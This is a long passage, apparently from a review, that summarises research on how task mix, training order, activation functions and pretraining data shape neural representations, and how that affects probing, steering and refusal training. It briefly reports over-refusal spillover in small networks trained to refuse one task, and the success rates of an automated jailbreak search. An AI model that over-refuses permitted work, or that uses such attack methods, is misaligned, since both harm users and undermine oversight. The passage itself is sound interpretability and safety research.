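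Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) describe a similar effect in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*. They studied in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its input. During training, such models often make almost no progress for a long time and then improve suddenly. They found that mixing several tasks shortened this period of slow progress, although one would expect a harder mixture to lengthen it. They suggest that the slow part is finding a structure the tasks share. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reproduces the result with three families of mathematical functions and notes that there is still no clear theory of when and how diversity helps.

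This gives developers a second use for auxiliary tasks, which is to make a concept easier to learn. In the bird example, naming wing colour stops the network from relying on the background. In the crossing example, the network had no easy alternative to the map, but it still did not find the map until another task helped. So a network may not form a concept even when its task logically requires one.

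### Adding Atlantis

Park then tested whether the seven-task network could extend its map to 100 invented cities in the middle of the Atlantic, called Atlantis, which were not in the original training. Park fine-tuned the network on 100,000 questions for each chosen task, each mentioning at least one Atlantis city, along with some of the old questions to prevent forgetting. The correct answers to the old questions stayed the same, since adding a city does not change the distance between Paris and Rome.

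If the network used a single map for everything, it should learn Atlantis from angle questions and then be able to answer compass questions about it. Park measured this transfer for each task alone and then for all 21 pairs of tasks. Park expected the network to do about as well on each test after fine-tuning on a pair as it had after fine-tuning on the better of the two tasks alone. Pairs that included the distance task repeatedly did worse than this. Adding 100,000 correct distance answers to the data made the network worse at other questions about the new cities.

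The network's internal activity showed a corresponding failure. Park fitted a linear probe on ordinary cities only and used it to locate the Atlantis cities. The probe placed them fairly well after the network was fine-tuned on angle and compass questions, but failed completely after fine-tuning on distance and perimeter questions. Across all the pairs, coordinate errors were nearly ten times larger when the distance task was included.

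Two further experiments ruled out simple explanations. When Atlantis was part of the original training, probes located its cities as well as any others, so their position was not the problem. A network with about four times as many weights had the same trouble with the distance task, so lack of capacity does not seem to be the cause.

This failure would be easy to miss. The probe still worked on ordinary cities, so testing it on those would not have revealed a problem. Refitting it with some Atlantis cities included would not have helped much either, because the maps from the good and bad fine-tuning runs then looked only subtly different in two-dimensional plots, though the difference became obvious in three dimensions. Refitting is sensible when a concept's direction has moved, as in Dingeto's experiments described earlier, but here it would have partly hidden that the network stored the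 new cities separately. A better check is to test the new cities on tasks that were not part of the fine-tuning, because the network could answer those only if the old and new cities shared a map.

### Using a map and updating it

Park explains the result by arguing that a network's representation can be organised in the forward pass but not in the backward pass. The seven-task network used one map for all its tasks in the forward pass, which computes an answer from an input. The backward pass computes how each weight should change to reduce an error, and nothing forces those changes to follow the map's structure.

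Suppose the network is learning that a new city lies 500 units from Lisbon. It could move the city to a suitable place on the shared map, which would also improve its answers about angles and directions. Or it could store something about the city that only the distance calculation uses. Both reduce the error on the distance question, and nothing in training favors the one a person would choose. Park suggests that the distance task led the network to the second solution, with the new cities in "hidden spaces" that neither PCA nor the original probe could detect.

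The fourth test of an oversight-friendly concept, persistence through further training, therefore covers both whether the concept survives for old cases and whether it extends to new ones. The map of the old cities survived fine-tuning, so in one sense the concept of location persisted, but it did not reliably extend to new cities. An overseer who relies on a probe to detect harmful requests would want both, since people keep inventing new kinds of request.

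Park calls tasks like distance "divergent", meaning that a network trained on the task alone has a low CKA score with networks trained on other tasks. Park cautions that the link between divergence and harm is correlational, so divergence may not be a reliable warning sign for developers choosing fine-tuning tasks. Including distance questions did cause the harm, since Park controlled the fine-tuning data. But nobody has shown that the unusual geometry was the reason, or that making it more ordinary would prevent the harm. Across single tasks, divergence predicted transfer only weakly, and the strong result depends on one clearly divergent task. Some other peculiarity of distance questions could explain the evidence equally well.

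The warning sign is also hard to apply to a language model. Predicting text involves thousands of tasks that nobody has listed, such as completing a rhyme or keeping track of who is speaking, and a developer can't train a separate model on each one to compare their geometries. Park's seven tasks also all depend on the same two numbers for each city, which may be why two or three of them were enough for the maps to converge. The tasks in ordinary text depend on many different variables and only partly share them. In the Atlantis pairs, distance questions made up half of the new material. We can't tell from an experiment of this size whether one divergent task among thousands would do the same damage or hardly any.

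### Labels and activation functions

Even with the tasks fixed, other design choices, such as the activation function, affect the geometry. Alleman and colleagues compared tanh and ReLU networks on randomly placed clusters, then varied how well the labels matched the inputs. At one extreme, the four clusters sat at the corners of a square and opposite corners shared a label, so no straight line could separate the labels. Neither type of network formed a clean representation of the label in its single internal layer. As the clusters moved towards an arrangement where a straight line could separate the labels, tanh networks switched abruptly to representing little except the label, while ReLU networks changed gradually and always kept clear traces of the inputs.

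Alleman and colleagues also trained networks to predict two labels at once, with a different combination for each of the four clusters. This is like asking the bird network to report both the type of bird and the background. In the ReLU networks, roughly half of the units came to respond mainly to a single cluster, the equivalent of "waterbird over land", rather than to the bird alone or the background alone. The representations in the tanh networks matched the two labels more closely.

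To find the cause, they changed the ReLU function so that it levelled off at high values as well as low ones. The modified networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. A unit that levels off at both ends stops learning from inputs it already responds to strongly, which prevents it from specialising in one cluster. The same difference between ReLU and tanh networks appeared in networks with five or ten internal layers, and in image networks trained on photographs, though its size varied.

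Although tanh networks discard information, they tended to represent each trained label in the same direction regardless of the input's other properties. This is an advantage for an overseer, because steering requires a direction that stays consistent across inputs.

### Performing tasks together or one at a time

A network can also learn several tasks without ever having to perform two of them at once. In *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020) argue that this affects whether the tasks share a representation.

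They simulated a drone over an ocean containing whales, dolphins, orcas and boats. The drone received a GPS position and a camera image, and it could use either one to report a location or name an object, which makes four tasks. An extra input specified which task the network should perform. In each training step, the network performed either one task or two tasks with different inputs and different outputs, such as reporting the location given by the GPS while naming the object in the image.

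Sharing causes interference in the second case. If the network uses one representation of the image for both naming and locating, then processing the image to name a whale also sends the whale's location towards the location output, where it interferes with the answer from the GPS. The network can avoid this by representing the image separately for each task. When it performs only one task at a time, this interference doesn't occur, and sharing lets it learn faster.

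Ravi and colleagues first varied how much the tasks shared by fixing which units each task could use. With more overlap, the network learned faster but made more errors when it performed two tasks at once. They then let the network learn which units to use for each task, starting from heavily shared units, and varied the proportion of training in which it performed two tasks at once, from none to 90%. The examples and their order stayed the same. As the proportion rose, the network learned more slowly and its average activity for the two image tasks became less alike, especially in the later layers.

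The results on cities fit this pattern, since Park's networks answered one question at a time and formed a shared map. The recurrent networks of Vafidis and colleagues are also consistent with it, even though they answered many tasks at once and still formed a single map. All of their answers concerned the same input, so they could not interfere with each other the way a GPS position and an image can. Naming both the bird and its wing colour from one photograph avoids interference for the same reason.

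This is in tension with another of their experiments, in which a signal determined which of two tasks a network performed on each trial, and the network still separated the tasks. Ravi and colleagues' networks started out with heavily shared units and had to be pushed away from sharing, which may partly explain the difference.

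## Experiments on the order of training

Ravi and colleagues varied how often a network performed two tasks at once, but a developer can also vary when the network learns each task. The city maps in Park's networks settled early in training, which suggests that order matters, but those networks trained on all their tasks from the start. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues varied the timing directly in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026). They used tasks simple enough that they could trace how a network performed each one.

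### Two copying tasks

The network reads four short strings of letters, each followed by a label, and then a fifth string whose label it has to supply. The label is always the string's first letter in some sequences and its last letter in others, so "jaegm" gets either "j" or "m". The sequence doesn't name the task, so the network has to infer it from the four examples.

Bruijns and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers with two curricula. In the balanced curriculum, half the sequences came from each task throughout. In the imbalanced curriculum, 90% were copy-last sequences at the start, and that share gradually fell to 50%. All 100 networks on the imbalanced curriculum learned to solve new sequences of both kinds, compared with 22 of the 100 on the balanced curriculum. The other 78 learned that the answer was either the first letter or the last, but kept guessing between the two.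 Their error on the 20,000 training sequences still kept falling because they were memorising those sequences.

Even when Bruijns and colleagues prevented memorisation by generating new sequences for every pass, none of 20 balanced networks learned both tasks, compared with 19 of 20 imbalanced ones. The balanced networks seem to have been stuck in the same way as the network that trained only on Park's crossing questions. Under the imbalanced curriculum, always copying the last letter is right 90% of the time at first, so the network can master one task before it has to tell the two apart.

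It made no difference which task came first. The mix did not have to change during training either. All the networks trained on a constant 85:15 mix also learned both tasks, though more slowly. Bruijns and colleagues regard the constant mix as a hidden curriculum, because the network still learns the more common task first. That is plausible, but it means the copying experiment does not fully separate the effect of order from that of proportion. Over all of training, the imbalanced networks saw about twice as many copy-last sequences as copy-first ones.

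LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, isolated the effect of order more cleanly by showing every network the same examples the same number of times. The task was modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Networks trained with either of two fixed orders reached 99.5% accuracy on new problems within 700 passes through the data, whereas reshuffling the order on every pass gave 0.30% accuracy after 5,000 passes.

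### Separate circuits and shared ones

Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each position separately. To find out which parts each copying task needed, Bruijns and colleagues ablated the second layer's attention block, replacing its output with an average over many sequences. In the imbalanced networks, accuracy fell to 2% on copy-first but stayed at 99% on copy-last. In the 22 balanced networks that had learned both tasks, accuracy fell to 52% on copy-first and 43% on copy-last, roughly what a network would score by guessing between the two letters.

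They also used patching. They relabelled the four examples in a sequence to follow the other rule, which made the network give the other task's answer. They then restored one part of the network's activity to its value on the original sequence and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back. The table gives the results for the attention keys, which help determine the positions that attention draws on, and for the input to the feed-forward block.

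| Part restored in the second layer | Imbalanced, copy-first | Imbalanced, copy-last | Balanced, copy-first | Balanced, copy-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention keys | 81% | 39% | 100% | 99% |
| Feed-forward input | 55% | 89% | 0% | 0% |

The balanced networks routed both tasks through attention. The imbalanced networks relied mainly on attention for copy-first and mainly on the feed-forward block for copy-last. This separation was partial, and the figures for the imbalanced networks varied widely between runs. Restoring the keys together with the values (the information that attention carries across) fully recovered both tasks in both kinds of network. The attention block in the imbalanced networks could therefore still perform copy-last, although the ablation showed that the network did not need it for that task.

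A linear probe could reliably identify which task the network was performing only in the imbalanced networks. The successful balanced networks must still distinguish the tasks somehow, since they give different answers to the same string depending on the task.

### Teaching a network to refuse one task

Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks to answer one task with a special refusal symbol and to keep performing the other. This is a small-scale version of training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. 90% of the fine-tuning sequences came from the task to refuse, and the rest from the task to keep.

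The imbalanced networks learned to refuse the right task and rarely refused the other. The balanced networks started refusing both, and their accuracy on the task they were supposed to keep performing fell before recovering. The recovery may be partly due to the ordinary examples of that task in the fine-tuning data, but the developer of a large model can't include examples of every ability that a new refusal might disrupt.

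Patching the fine-tuned networks showed that refusal used the same parts as the original tasks. This would explain the spillover, because changing a shared part is likely to affect both. A few balanced networks, trained with other settings, happened to develop specialised parts and over-refused less. This supports the circuit-based explanation, since these networks had the same curriculum as the ones that over-refused more.

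The third test of an oversight-friendly concept is how well a developer can change one task without disturbing the other, and the order of training clearly affected this in these networks. It is uncertain how far this extends to bigger networks, because the correlation between specialisation and over-refusal was −0.70 in two-layer networks but only −0.21 in four-layer ones.

### Rules first, violations later

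In a second experiment, Bruijns and colleagues used an artificial language whose sentences describe invented people by attributes such as name, job and pet. Five rules restrict which attributes can go together. For example, anyone called Alice has to be a builder, unless a rule with higher priority requires another job. The researchers trained four-layer networks on a mixture of sentences that followed the rules and sentences that broke them. The share of rule-breaking sentences either stayed at 40% or rose from 5% to 80%, with the same total number of rule-breaking sentences either way. They then fine-tuned the networks only on sentences that broke no rules.

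After fine-tuning, both groups of networks almost never broke a rule when they generated sentences freely. A difference appeared only when Bruijns and colleagues gave them 250 prompts that each triggered a rule and stopped just before the word it governed, such as a sentence that introduces Alice and stops before giving her job. On these prompts, the networks that had trained on a constant 40% gave more probability to rule-breaking answers.

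Other networks were trained on the reverse curriculum, in which rule-breaking sentences fell from 80% to 5%. Just before fine-tuning, they gave less probability to rule-breaking answers than networks on the rising curriculum did. After fine-tuning they gave more, so a developer who used this measure to choose between the two groups before fine-tuning would have picked the worse one. The reverse curriculum did about as badly as a constant 80% of rule-breaking sentences, and the rising curriculum did about as well as a constant 5%.

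Early data probably matters so much because the first layer settles early. In networks trained on the rising curriculum, the first layer's attention focused more strongly on the word that triggered the rule, such as the name "Alice". Cutting that connection also increased rule-breaking more than it did in the other networks, so the rule, besides being more robust, was easier to locate.

In the copying experiment either task could come first, but in the artificial language the rule-following sentences had to. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares authors with the copying experiments, offers a possible reason. In this study, 207 people sorted pictures of bugs into "good" and "bad". One feature, such as the shape of the wings, gave the right answer for six of the eight bugs, and the other two were exceptions. The researchers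 also trained a small network on each person's exact sequence of bugs.

When exceptions were absent at first and became more common, 65% of people ended up following the rule together with its exceptions, compared with 44% when the mix was constant and 19% when the exceptions were concentrated at the start. The networks ranked the same way, at 51%, 41% and 29%. Some of the difference came from what the learners had seen most recently. When Rubruck and colleagues gave every network the same final block of training, starting with exceptions no longer did harm, but starting with the rule still helped.

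Their explanation is that learners first compress the bugs onto the one dimension the rule uses, and then struggle to recover the features they discarded. In a network, a discarded feature produces almost no activity, so training barely adjusts the weights connected to it. Starting with the rule and then adding many exceptions pulled the two exceptional bugs further apart in the network's representation than a constant mix did.

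To test this, Rubruck and colleagues first trained each network on one of two other tasks. One task depended on a single feature and left the networks with a nearly one-dimensional representation, while the other required two features. The curriculum then improved accuracy on exceptions by about five percentage points in the first group and two in the second. This difference disappeared when the researchers froze the internal layer so that its representation could not change. More than a thousand people showed a similar pattern, though the researchers could not measure their representations directly.

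### Easy features dominate even when they come second

Training order is only one influence on a representation. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report two features of a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, so their accuracy gave no reason to expect one feature to be more prominent in their representations.

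Lampinen and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer an easy feature and a hard feature each explained. The easy feature explained far more. When they trained networks to master the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more.

Part of the reason is that a network can represent a hard feature in many ways. For example, it might record which of the 16 combinations of the four inputs is present and work out "odd" or "even" from that. When Lampinen and colleagues counted all the activity related to such combinations, the gap disappeared, but only in networks that had learned the hard feature first. Training a concept early did increase the activity related to it, but much of that activity represented the input combinations, and "odd or even", the concept a person would look for, was still represented relatively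 weakly.

Faint features are easy to miss in a plot of a network's main directions of variation. In these networks, the two main directions separated the inputs by the easy feature and showed almost nothing of the hard one. A similar plot revealed the map in Park's city networks, but here it would mislead, because it shows how prominent a concept is, not how much the network relies on it. Lampinen and colleagues could steer a network to flip its answer about the hard feature without changing its answer about the easy one, and this took a smaller push than flipping its answer about the easy feature.

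A developer can make a concept more prominent by including it in more training examples, as well as by training it early. Features that were present in 10% of the examples explained less variation than equally difficult features that were present in 50%. Networks usually represent easier features more strongly, but there are exceptions. One standard type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Some networks represented the harder feature slightly more strongly when they were trained with both Adam, a common optimiser, and dropout, which randomly switches off units. A developer would therefore have to check how a curriculum affects the particular kind of network in use.

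### The order language models follow anyway

Curricula are useful only if developers can control what a model learns first. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that language models acquire basic skills in much the same order without anyone arranging it. They tested copies, saved during training, of models with 410 million to 13 billion weights on 91 small tasks, such as copying a word, making it plural or translating it. They recorded when each model first passed a fixed level of accuracy on each task.

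Copying came early in every model, followed by simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that require knowledge, and finally the harder combinations. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders in which they learned these skills averaged 0.81, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The correlation was 0.87 between Amber and Crystal, although Amber had trained mostly on ordinary language and Crystal on a mixture oriented towards code. Changing the proportions of the data evidently does not change the order very much.

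Some skills tended to depend on others. In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task, such as translating a word and then putting it in capitals, emerged no earlier than any of its parts. In the other 22 cases, it emerged before at least one of them.

The agreement between models also depends on when a task counts as learned. When Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score, the correlations fell substantially. They argue that this measure is misleading because a weak model can reach most of its best score without being any good at the task. With fixed score thresholds, the tasks a model never learned all tied for last, which may make the models look more alike if most of them failed to learn the same tasks.

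Liu and colleagues studied existing models and did not try to change the order in which skills emerge, so their results do not show that a deliberate curriculum would fail. The results do suggest that a curriculum for a language model has to work with a strong natural order, at least for simple skills. The 91 tasks do not test whether concepts that matter more for oversight, such as harmfulness or honesty, also have a natural place in that order.

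Liu and colleagues also found that tasks with similar internal representations improved at similar times. This could be because learning two tasks together causes a model to represent them alike, as in the copying experiment, or because related tasks need the same computation and so improve together. The copying experiment avoids this ambiguity because it changed only the timing and proportions of the tasks, not the tasks themselves.

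### The same picture from two different networks

The successful copying networks gave the same answers whichever curriculum they had followed, but their circuits differed. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a general problem, and that a model's good performance is weak evidence about the quality of its representations.

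Kumar and colleagues studied networks that each produce a single picture. The input is the position of a point, and the output is its colour. Any unit's activity across all positions is therefore a picture too, and these pictures show how the network builds the image layer by layer. One network, which produces a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 images. The site then altered the networks behind those favourites to produce the next generation. The researchers then used ordinary gradient descent to train a network of the same shape, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull.

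The two skulls look identical. In the bred network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or make one eye wink. In the trained network, the two sides become symmetrical only at the output layer, and changing a weight distorts the picture in ways with no obvious meaning.

Kumar and colleagues say that the trained network has a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because it stores the same knowledge, such as the shape of one side of a face, in several unconnected pieces. It is entangled because things that ought to be independent affect one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which stores each regularity once and keeps independent ones separate. A fractured concept is especially hard for an overseer to correct, because correcting one copy leaves the others unchanged.

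They attribute the difference largely to order. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like faces, and looked something like a face before they looked like a skull, so later versions inherited the symmetry. Gradient descent was trained on the finished picture from the start. Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models have a similar problem, because they encounter arithmetic and calculus at the same time and may develop a makeshift arithmetic just for calculus. Their example is GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, which could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 could add both. That might mean the knowledge had become unified, or only that its separate pieces now covered more cases.

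The comparison between the skulls shows that networks with identical outputs can have very different internals, but it is weaker evidence about what causes the difference. The bred network started small and grew, people selected its ancestors, and no one was aiming at a skull. Any of these could have contributed. Kumar and colleagues point to earlier work in which the same breeding algorithm, aimed at a target picture, produced more bloated networks, so they suspect that the open-ended search mattered more than the algorithm. Training on a single skull is also a poor way to teach a network symmetry, and they acknowledge that a network trained on a great many skulls might form a unified representation.

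They also don't expect hand-made curricula to solve the problem. A more sensible order might help somewhat, but nobody can work out the best order for everything on the internet, down to whether a model should learn about toasters before ovens.

### Rewarding regular structure directly

If nobody can plan the order, a developer could try to encourage regular structure whatever the order. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, a reply that includes two of the researchers behind the skull comparison, do this with a second network called a unified factored organiser. The organiser tries to compress the main network's activity into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The main network trains to reduce

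total error = task error + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the pressure. Regular patterns are easier to reconstruct than irregular ones, so the main network does better if it can solve its task with regular activity. It can't cheat by making all its activity small, because the method rescales the activity first. The organiser itself learns only from the activity that it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it would gradually adapt to the irregular patterns, and the pressure on the main network would ease.

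Sheppard and colleagues first trained networks to draw a butterfly from Picbreeder. With an organiser, more units had symmetrical patterns that resembled parts of the butterfly, but the networks drew its small body slightly less accurately. The results also varied with the random starting weights.

A numerical test used grokking, in which a network fits its training problems quickly but learns to solve new ones only much later. Transformers learned division in modular arithmetic from half of the 9,312 possible problems. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the typical network needed 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the other half. Adding the best organiser reduced this to 8,000 steps, a 12.25-fold speed-up. Without weight decay, the number of steps fell from 1,255,000 to 11,000, a 114-fold speed-up, though two of the eight runs never succeeded.

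Other versions did less well. The weakest was only about twice as fast with weight decay, and without weight decay it succeeded in one run out of eight. The fastest version needs a separate slot in the organiser for every possible input, which is not feasible for a language model. A more practical version processes one input at a time. It was 7.5 times faster with weight decay and 78 times faster without, and all its runs succeeded. These figures count only the main network's training steps, not the extra computation for the organiser.

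In one version, an organiser with fixed random weights, which had learned nothing about regular structure, still made grokking about three times faster, so some of the benefit may come from forcing activity into fewer dimensions. Faster grokking is good evidence that the pressure helps a network find a general solution, but that solution need not consist of concepts that a person could name or edit. The butterfly pictures are more relevant to that question, but the evidence they provide is a visual comparison of a few networks.

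### Why training together helped in one case and hurt in another

Park's networks learned several tasks together and formed one map, which looks like the unified structure that Kumar and colleagues want. The copying networks were trained on two tasks together and, when they succeeded, formed one pathway that made it hard to change either task alone. These results seem to support opposite choices for a developer deciding whether to mix tasks from the start.

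The obvious explanation is that the copying tasks conflict. Each task requires a different answer for the same string, so applying the wrong rule almost always gives the wrong letter. Questions about cities are compatible, because a model can use one set of positions to answer all of them. The results of Lampinen and colleagues also fit this explanation. Their networks learned two compatible features together from the start, and steering could still change one answer without changing the other. However, those features depended on different inputs, so combining them would have had little benefit anyway.

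Conflict cannot be the whole explanation, because the copying tasks conflicted just as much under the imbalanced curriculum, and there the network largely separated them. At most, conflict explains why order mattered. Bruijns and colleagues' experiments can't confirm even that, since their artificial language also mixed conflicting data and they tested no compatible pair of tasks. The city and copying experiments also differ in whether the network is told its task. Each city question begins with the task's name, whereas a copying network has to infer the task from examples, and most of the balanced networks never learned to. Labelling the copying tasks would keep the conflict but remove the need for inference, which would show whether the conflict or the inference causes the difficulty.

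These findings may also conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers examined different parts of the computation. Park recorded how a network represented a city just after reading the city's code. Bruijns and colleagues studied how a network selected and produced its answer. A network could use the same map for every question and still have separate pathways for calculating distances and angles. An overseer might well want both, because correcting a city's position should change every answer about that city, while teaching the network to refuse distance questions should not affect its answers about angles.

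One could test this by training a city network to refuse distance questions and checking whether it starts refusing the others. If it did, mixing compatible tasks from the start would have the same drawback as mixing the copying tasks, despite the shared map. If it didn't, and a labelled version of the copying tasks still showed spillover, conflict would be a much more convincing explanation.

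## Language models pretrained on different proportions of data

Developers can change a language model's task mix by adding or removing kinds of text, and they routinely remove some kinds before pretraining. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes automated filters for personal data and not-safe-for-work content. Removing abusive text is usually meant to make a model write less of it, but a model that rarely reads abuse may form only a vague concept of it, which would make abuse harder to detect or suppress later.

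*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by pretraining language models on different amounts of toxic (abusive or hateful) text. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) instead studied existing models, counting how often facts appeared in the training data and checking which kinds of fact the models represented linearly.

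### Why a rare concept may overlap with others

Li and colleagues start from superposition, in which a network has more concepts than dimensions. They define the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept j

where each v is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones, so a concept's entanglement is its overlap with its closest neighbour. If the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from informality. The measure ignores the sign because opposite directions interfere with each other just as much as identical ones.

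Four dimensions have room for only four directions at right angles to one another, so 12 concepts in four dimensions must overlap, and we can work out by how much. Take the dot product of every direction with every direction, including itself, and add up the squares of all 144 results. The total is smallest when the directions fill the space evenly. Each dimension then has 12/4 = 3 units of squared length, and the total is 4 × 3² = 36. The dot products of directions with themselves account for 12 of this. The squares of the other 132 results must therefore add up to at least 24, an average of about 0.182. The largest can't be smaller than the average, so at least one pair of directions must overlap by √0.182, or about 0.43. For N concepts in M dimensions, the general formula is

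largest overlap ≥ √((N − M) ÷ ((N − 1)M))

One arrangement that comes close to this limit consists of the 12 directions that point equally along two of the four axes, with either the same sign or opposite signs. Each direction has an entanglement of exactly 0.5.

The limit applies to the most entangled concepts, so a single concept can be less entangled if the rest become more entangled. If one concept has a dimension to itself, the other 11 must share the remaining three, and their limit rises to about 0.52.

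To test whether the amount of data affects how much a concept's representation overlaps with others, Li and colleagues trained tiny transformers with four-dimensional activations. The data came from three generators, each producing four distinct sequences, and they treated each of the 12 sequences as a feature. They then reduced the amount of data from one generator. Its features were more entangled than the others when its data was scarce, and their entanglement fell towards the others' level, about 0.8, as its data increased. Even the features with plenty of data were far above 0.43, the minimum entanglement the geometry allows.

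### Adding 4chan text to a language model

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues pretrained several versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. They trained every version on the same amount of C4, a large collection of web text cleaned of most toxic material. To this they added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive discussion, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They trained two models at each proportion, with different random starting weights.

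The additional 4chan text did little harm to general ability. Average scores on eight standard tests stayed between 51% and 52%. Among models trained on the same total amount of text, accuracy on a broad knowledge test rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%.

To test how clearly each model represented toxicity, the researchers fitted a linear probe to each of its 384 attention heads to distinguish toxic from harmless statements. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none. This gain was small, but the model trained with 4chan text also had more heads with unusually accurate probes, and steering relies on those heads.

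The researchers did not calculate the entanglement of toxicity in these models, which would require knowing the directions of the other concepts too. A more accurate probe shows that toxicity is easier to read, but not that it overlaps less with the other concepts.

### More toxic before steering, less toxic after it

Li and colleagues steered each model at three strengths by shifting the activity of 30 heads away from toxicity. They gave the models 3,000 prompts from each of two collections, and an automatic rater scored the toxicity of the answers from 0 to 100. They measured side effects by recording how badly each model predicted ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column of the table.

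| Share of 4chan text | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

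The model that had read 4chan was more toxic than the clean model without steering, but less toxic when both were steered at any given strength. The side effects of steering at the same strength also differed between the two models. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's prediction error from 2.62 to 3.23, roughly the difference between choosing among 14 equally likely next words and choosing among 25.

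Comparing models with similar prediction errors is fairer. Weak steering made the 4chan model less toxic than medium steering made the clean model, and it damaged prediction less. The advantage was less consistent at higher strengths. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model had similar side effects, but the 4chan model was much less toxic on one collection and slightly more toxic on the other.

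Other methods besides steering also worked better after training on 4chan. When Li and colleagues simply instructed the models to be respectful, toxicity on the two collections fell to 29.1 and 24.8 in the 4chan model, compared with 32.1 and 31.0 in the clean one. Direct preference optimisation, which fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse answers, left the clean model at 38.9 and 29.7 but brought the 4chan model down to 27.5 and 13.0. After ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, the 4chan model's toxicity was only about two points lower than the clean model's on each collection.

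Two other methods added a toxicity label to each piece of pretraining text and then prompted the model for non-toxic output. They reduced toxicity to about 20 on ToxiGen but barely reduced it on RealToxicityPrompts. Weak steering of the 4chan model reduced toxicity more on both and damaged prediction less.

The benefit of 4chan text peaked at about 10%. Beyond that, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the steered clean model. With preference optimisation, toxicity was lowest at 10% on one collection and at 15% on the other, and had started to rise on both by 20%. More examples may make a concept clearer but also strengthen the habit of producing toxic text, until the habit outweighs the benefit. This would explain why toxicity fell and then rose, but the experiment did not measure the two effects separately.

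Steering also made the models harder to attack. Li and colleagues used an automated search for wording that gets a model to comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded about four times in five on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. That difference of 15 prompts could easily be chance.

Since the researchers controlled the data, the 4chan text must have caused most of the differences. Which aspect of the text mattered is less certain, because 4chan posts contain slang and argument as well as abuse, and the models with more 4chan text were also trained on more text in total. Comparing them with a model given the same amount of harmless forum discussion would have shown how much of the effect came from toxicity.

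### How often a fact must appear before it becomes linear

Merullo and colleagues examined 25 factual relations, such as the instrument a musician plays or the capital of a country. Each fact has a subject and an object. In "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", the subject is Miles Davis and the object is the trumpet. When a model completes the sentence, it transforms its representation of Miles Davis through many complicated steps into a representation that produces the word "trumpet". The test is whether one simple formula can replace those steps for every musician:

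o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the activity for the subject in a middle layer, and o is the activity in the last layer just before the model gives its answer. W is a table of numbers that multiplies s, and b is a fixed list of numbers added to the result. The researchers estimate W and b from eight examples by calculating how small changes in s affect o and averaging the results. They also rescale W for each relation.

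They then score the formula on faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is how often the formula predicts the model's answer. Causality is how often editing one subject with the formula makes the model give another subject's answer, for example completing "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar". They prefer causality because a model that gives almost the same answer to everything can get a high faithfulness score. Causality also tests intervention directly.

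Next, they counted how often the subject and object of each fact appeared in the same stretch of training text. They studied two OLMo models and GPT-J, an older open model with six billion weights. A relation's average count correlated with its causality score at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for counts of subjects alone and 0.59 for counts of objects alone.

Merullo and colleagues treated a relation as almost perfectly linear when its causality score was above 0.9. Relations consistently reached this level when their subjects and objects had appeared together, on average, at least:

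- about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B
- about 2,000 times for GPT-J
- about 4,000 times for OLMo-1B

Some relations became linear with fewer appearances, so the thresholds are not strict requirements. The pattern held at every stage of OLMo's training that the researchers checked, from 41 billion tokens (words and word fragments) to about two trillion. Even at the earliest stages, relations that were common enough in the text were usually linear. Larger models may need fewer examples, but the researchers point out that three models are too few to establish this.

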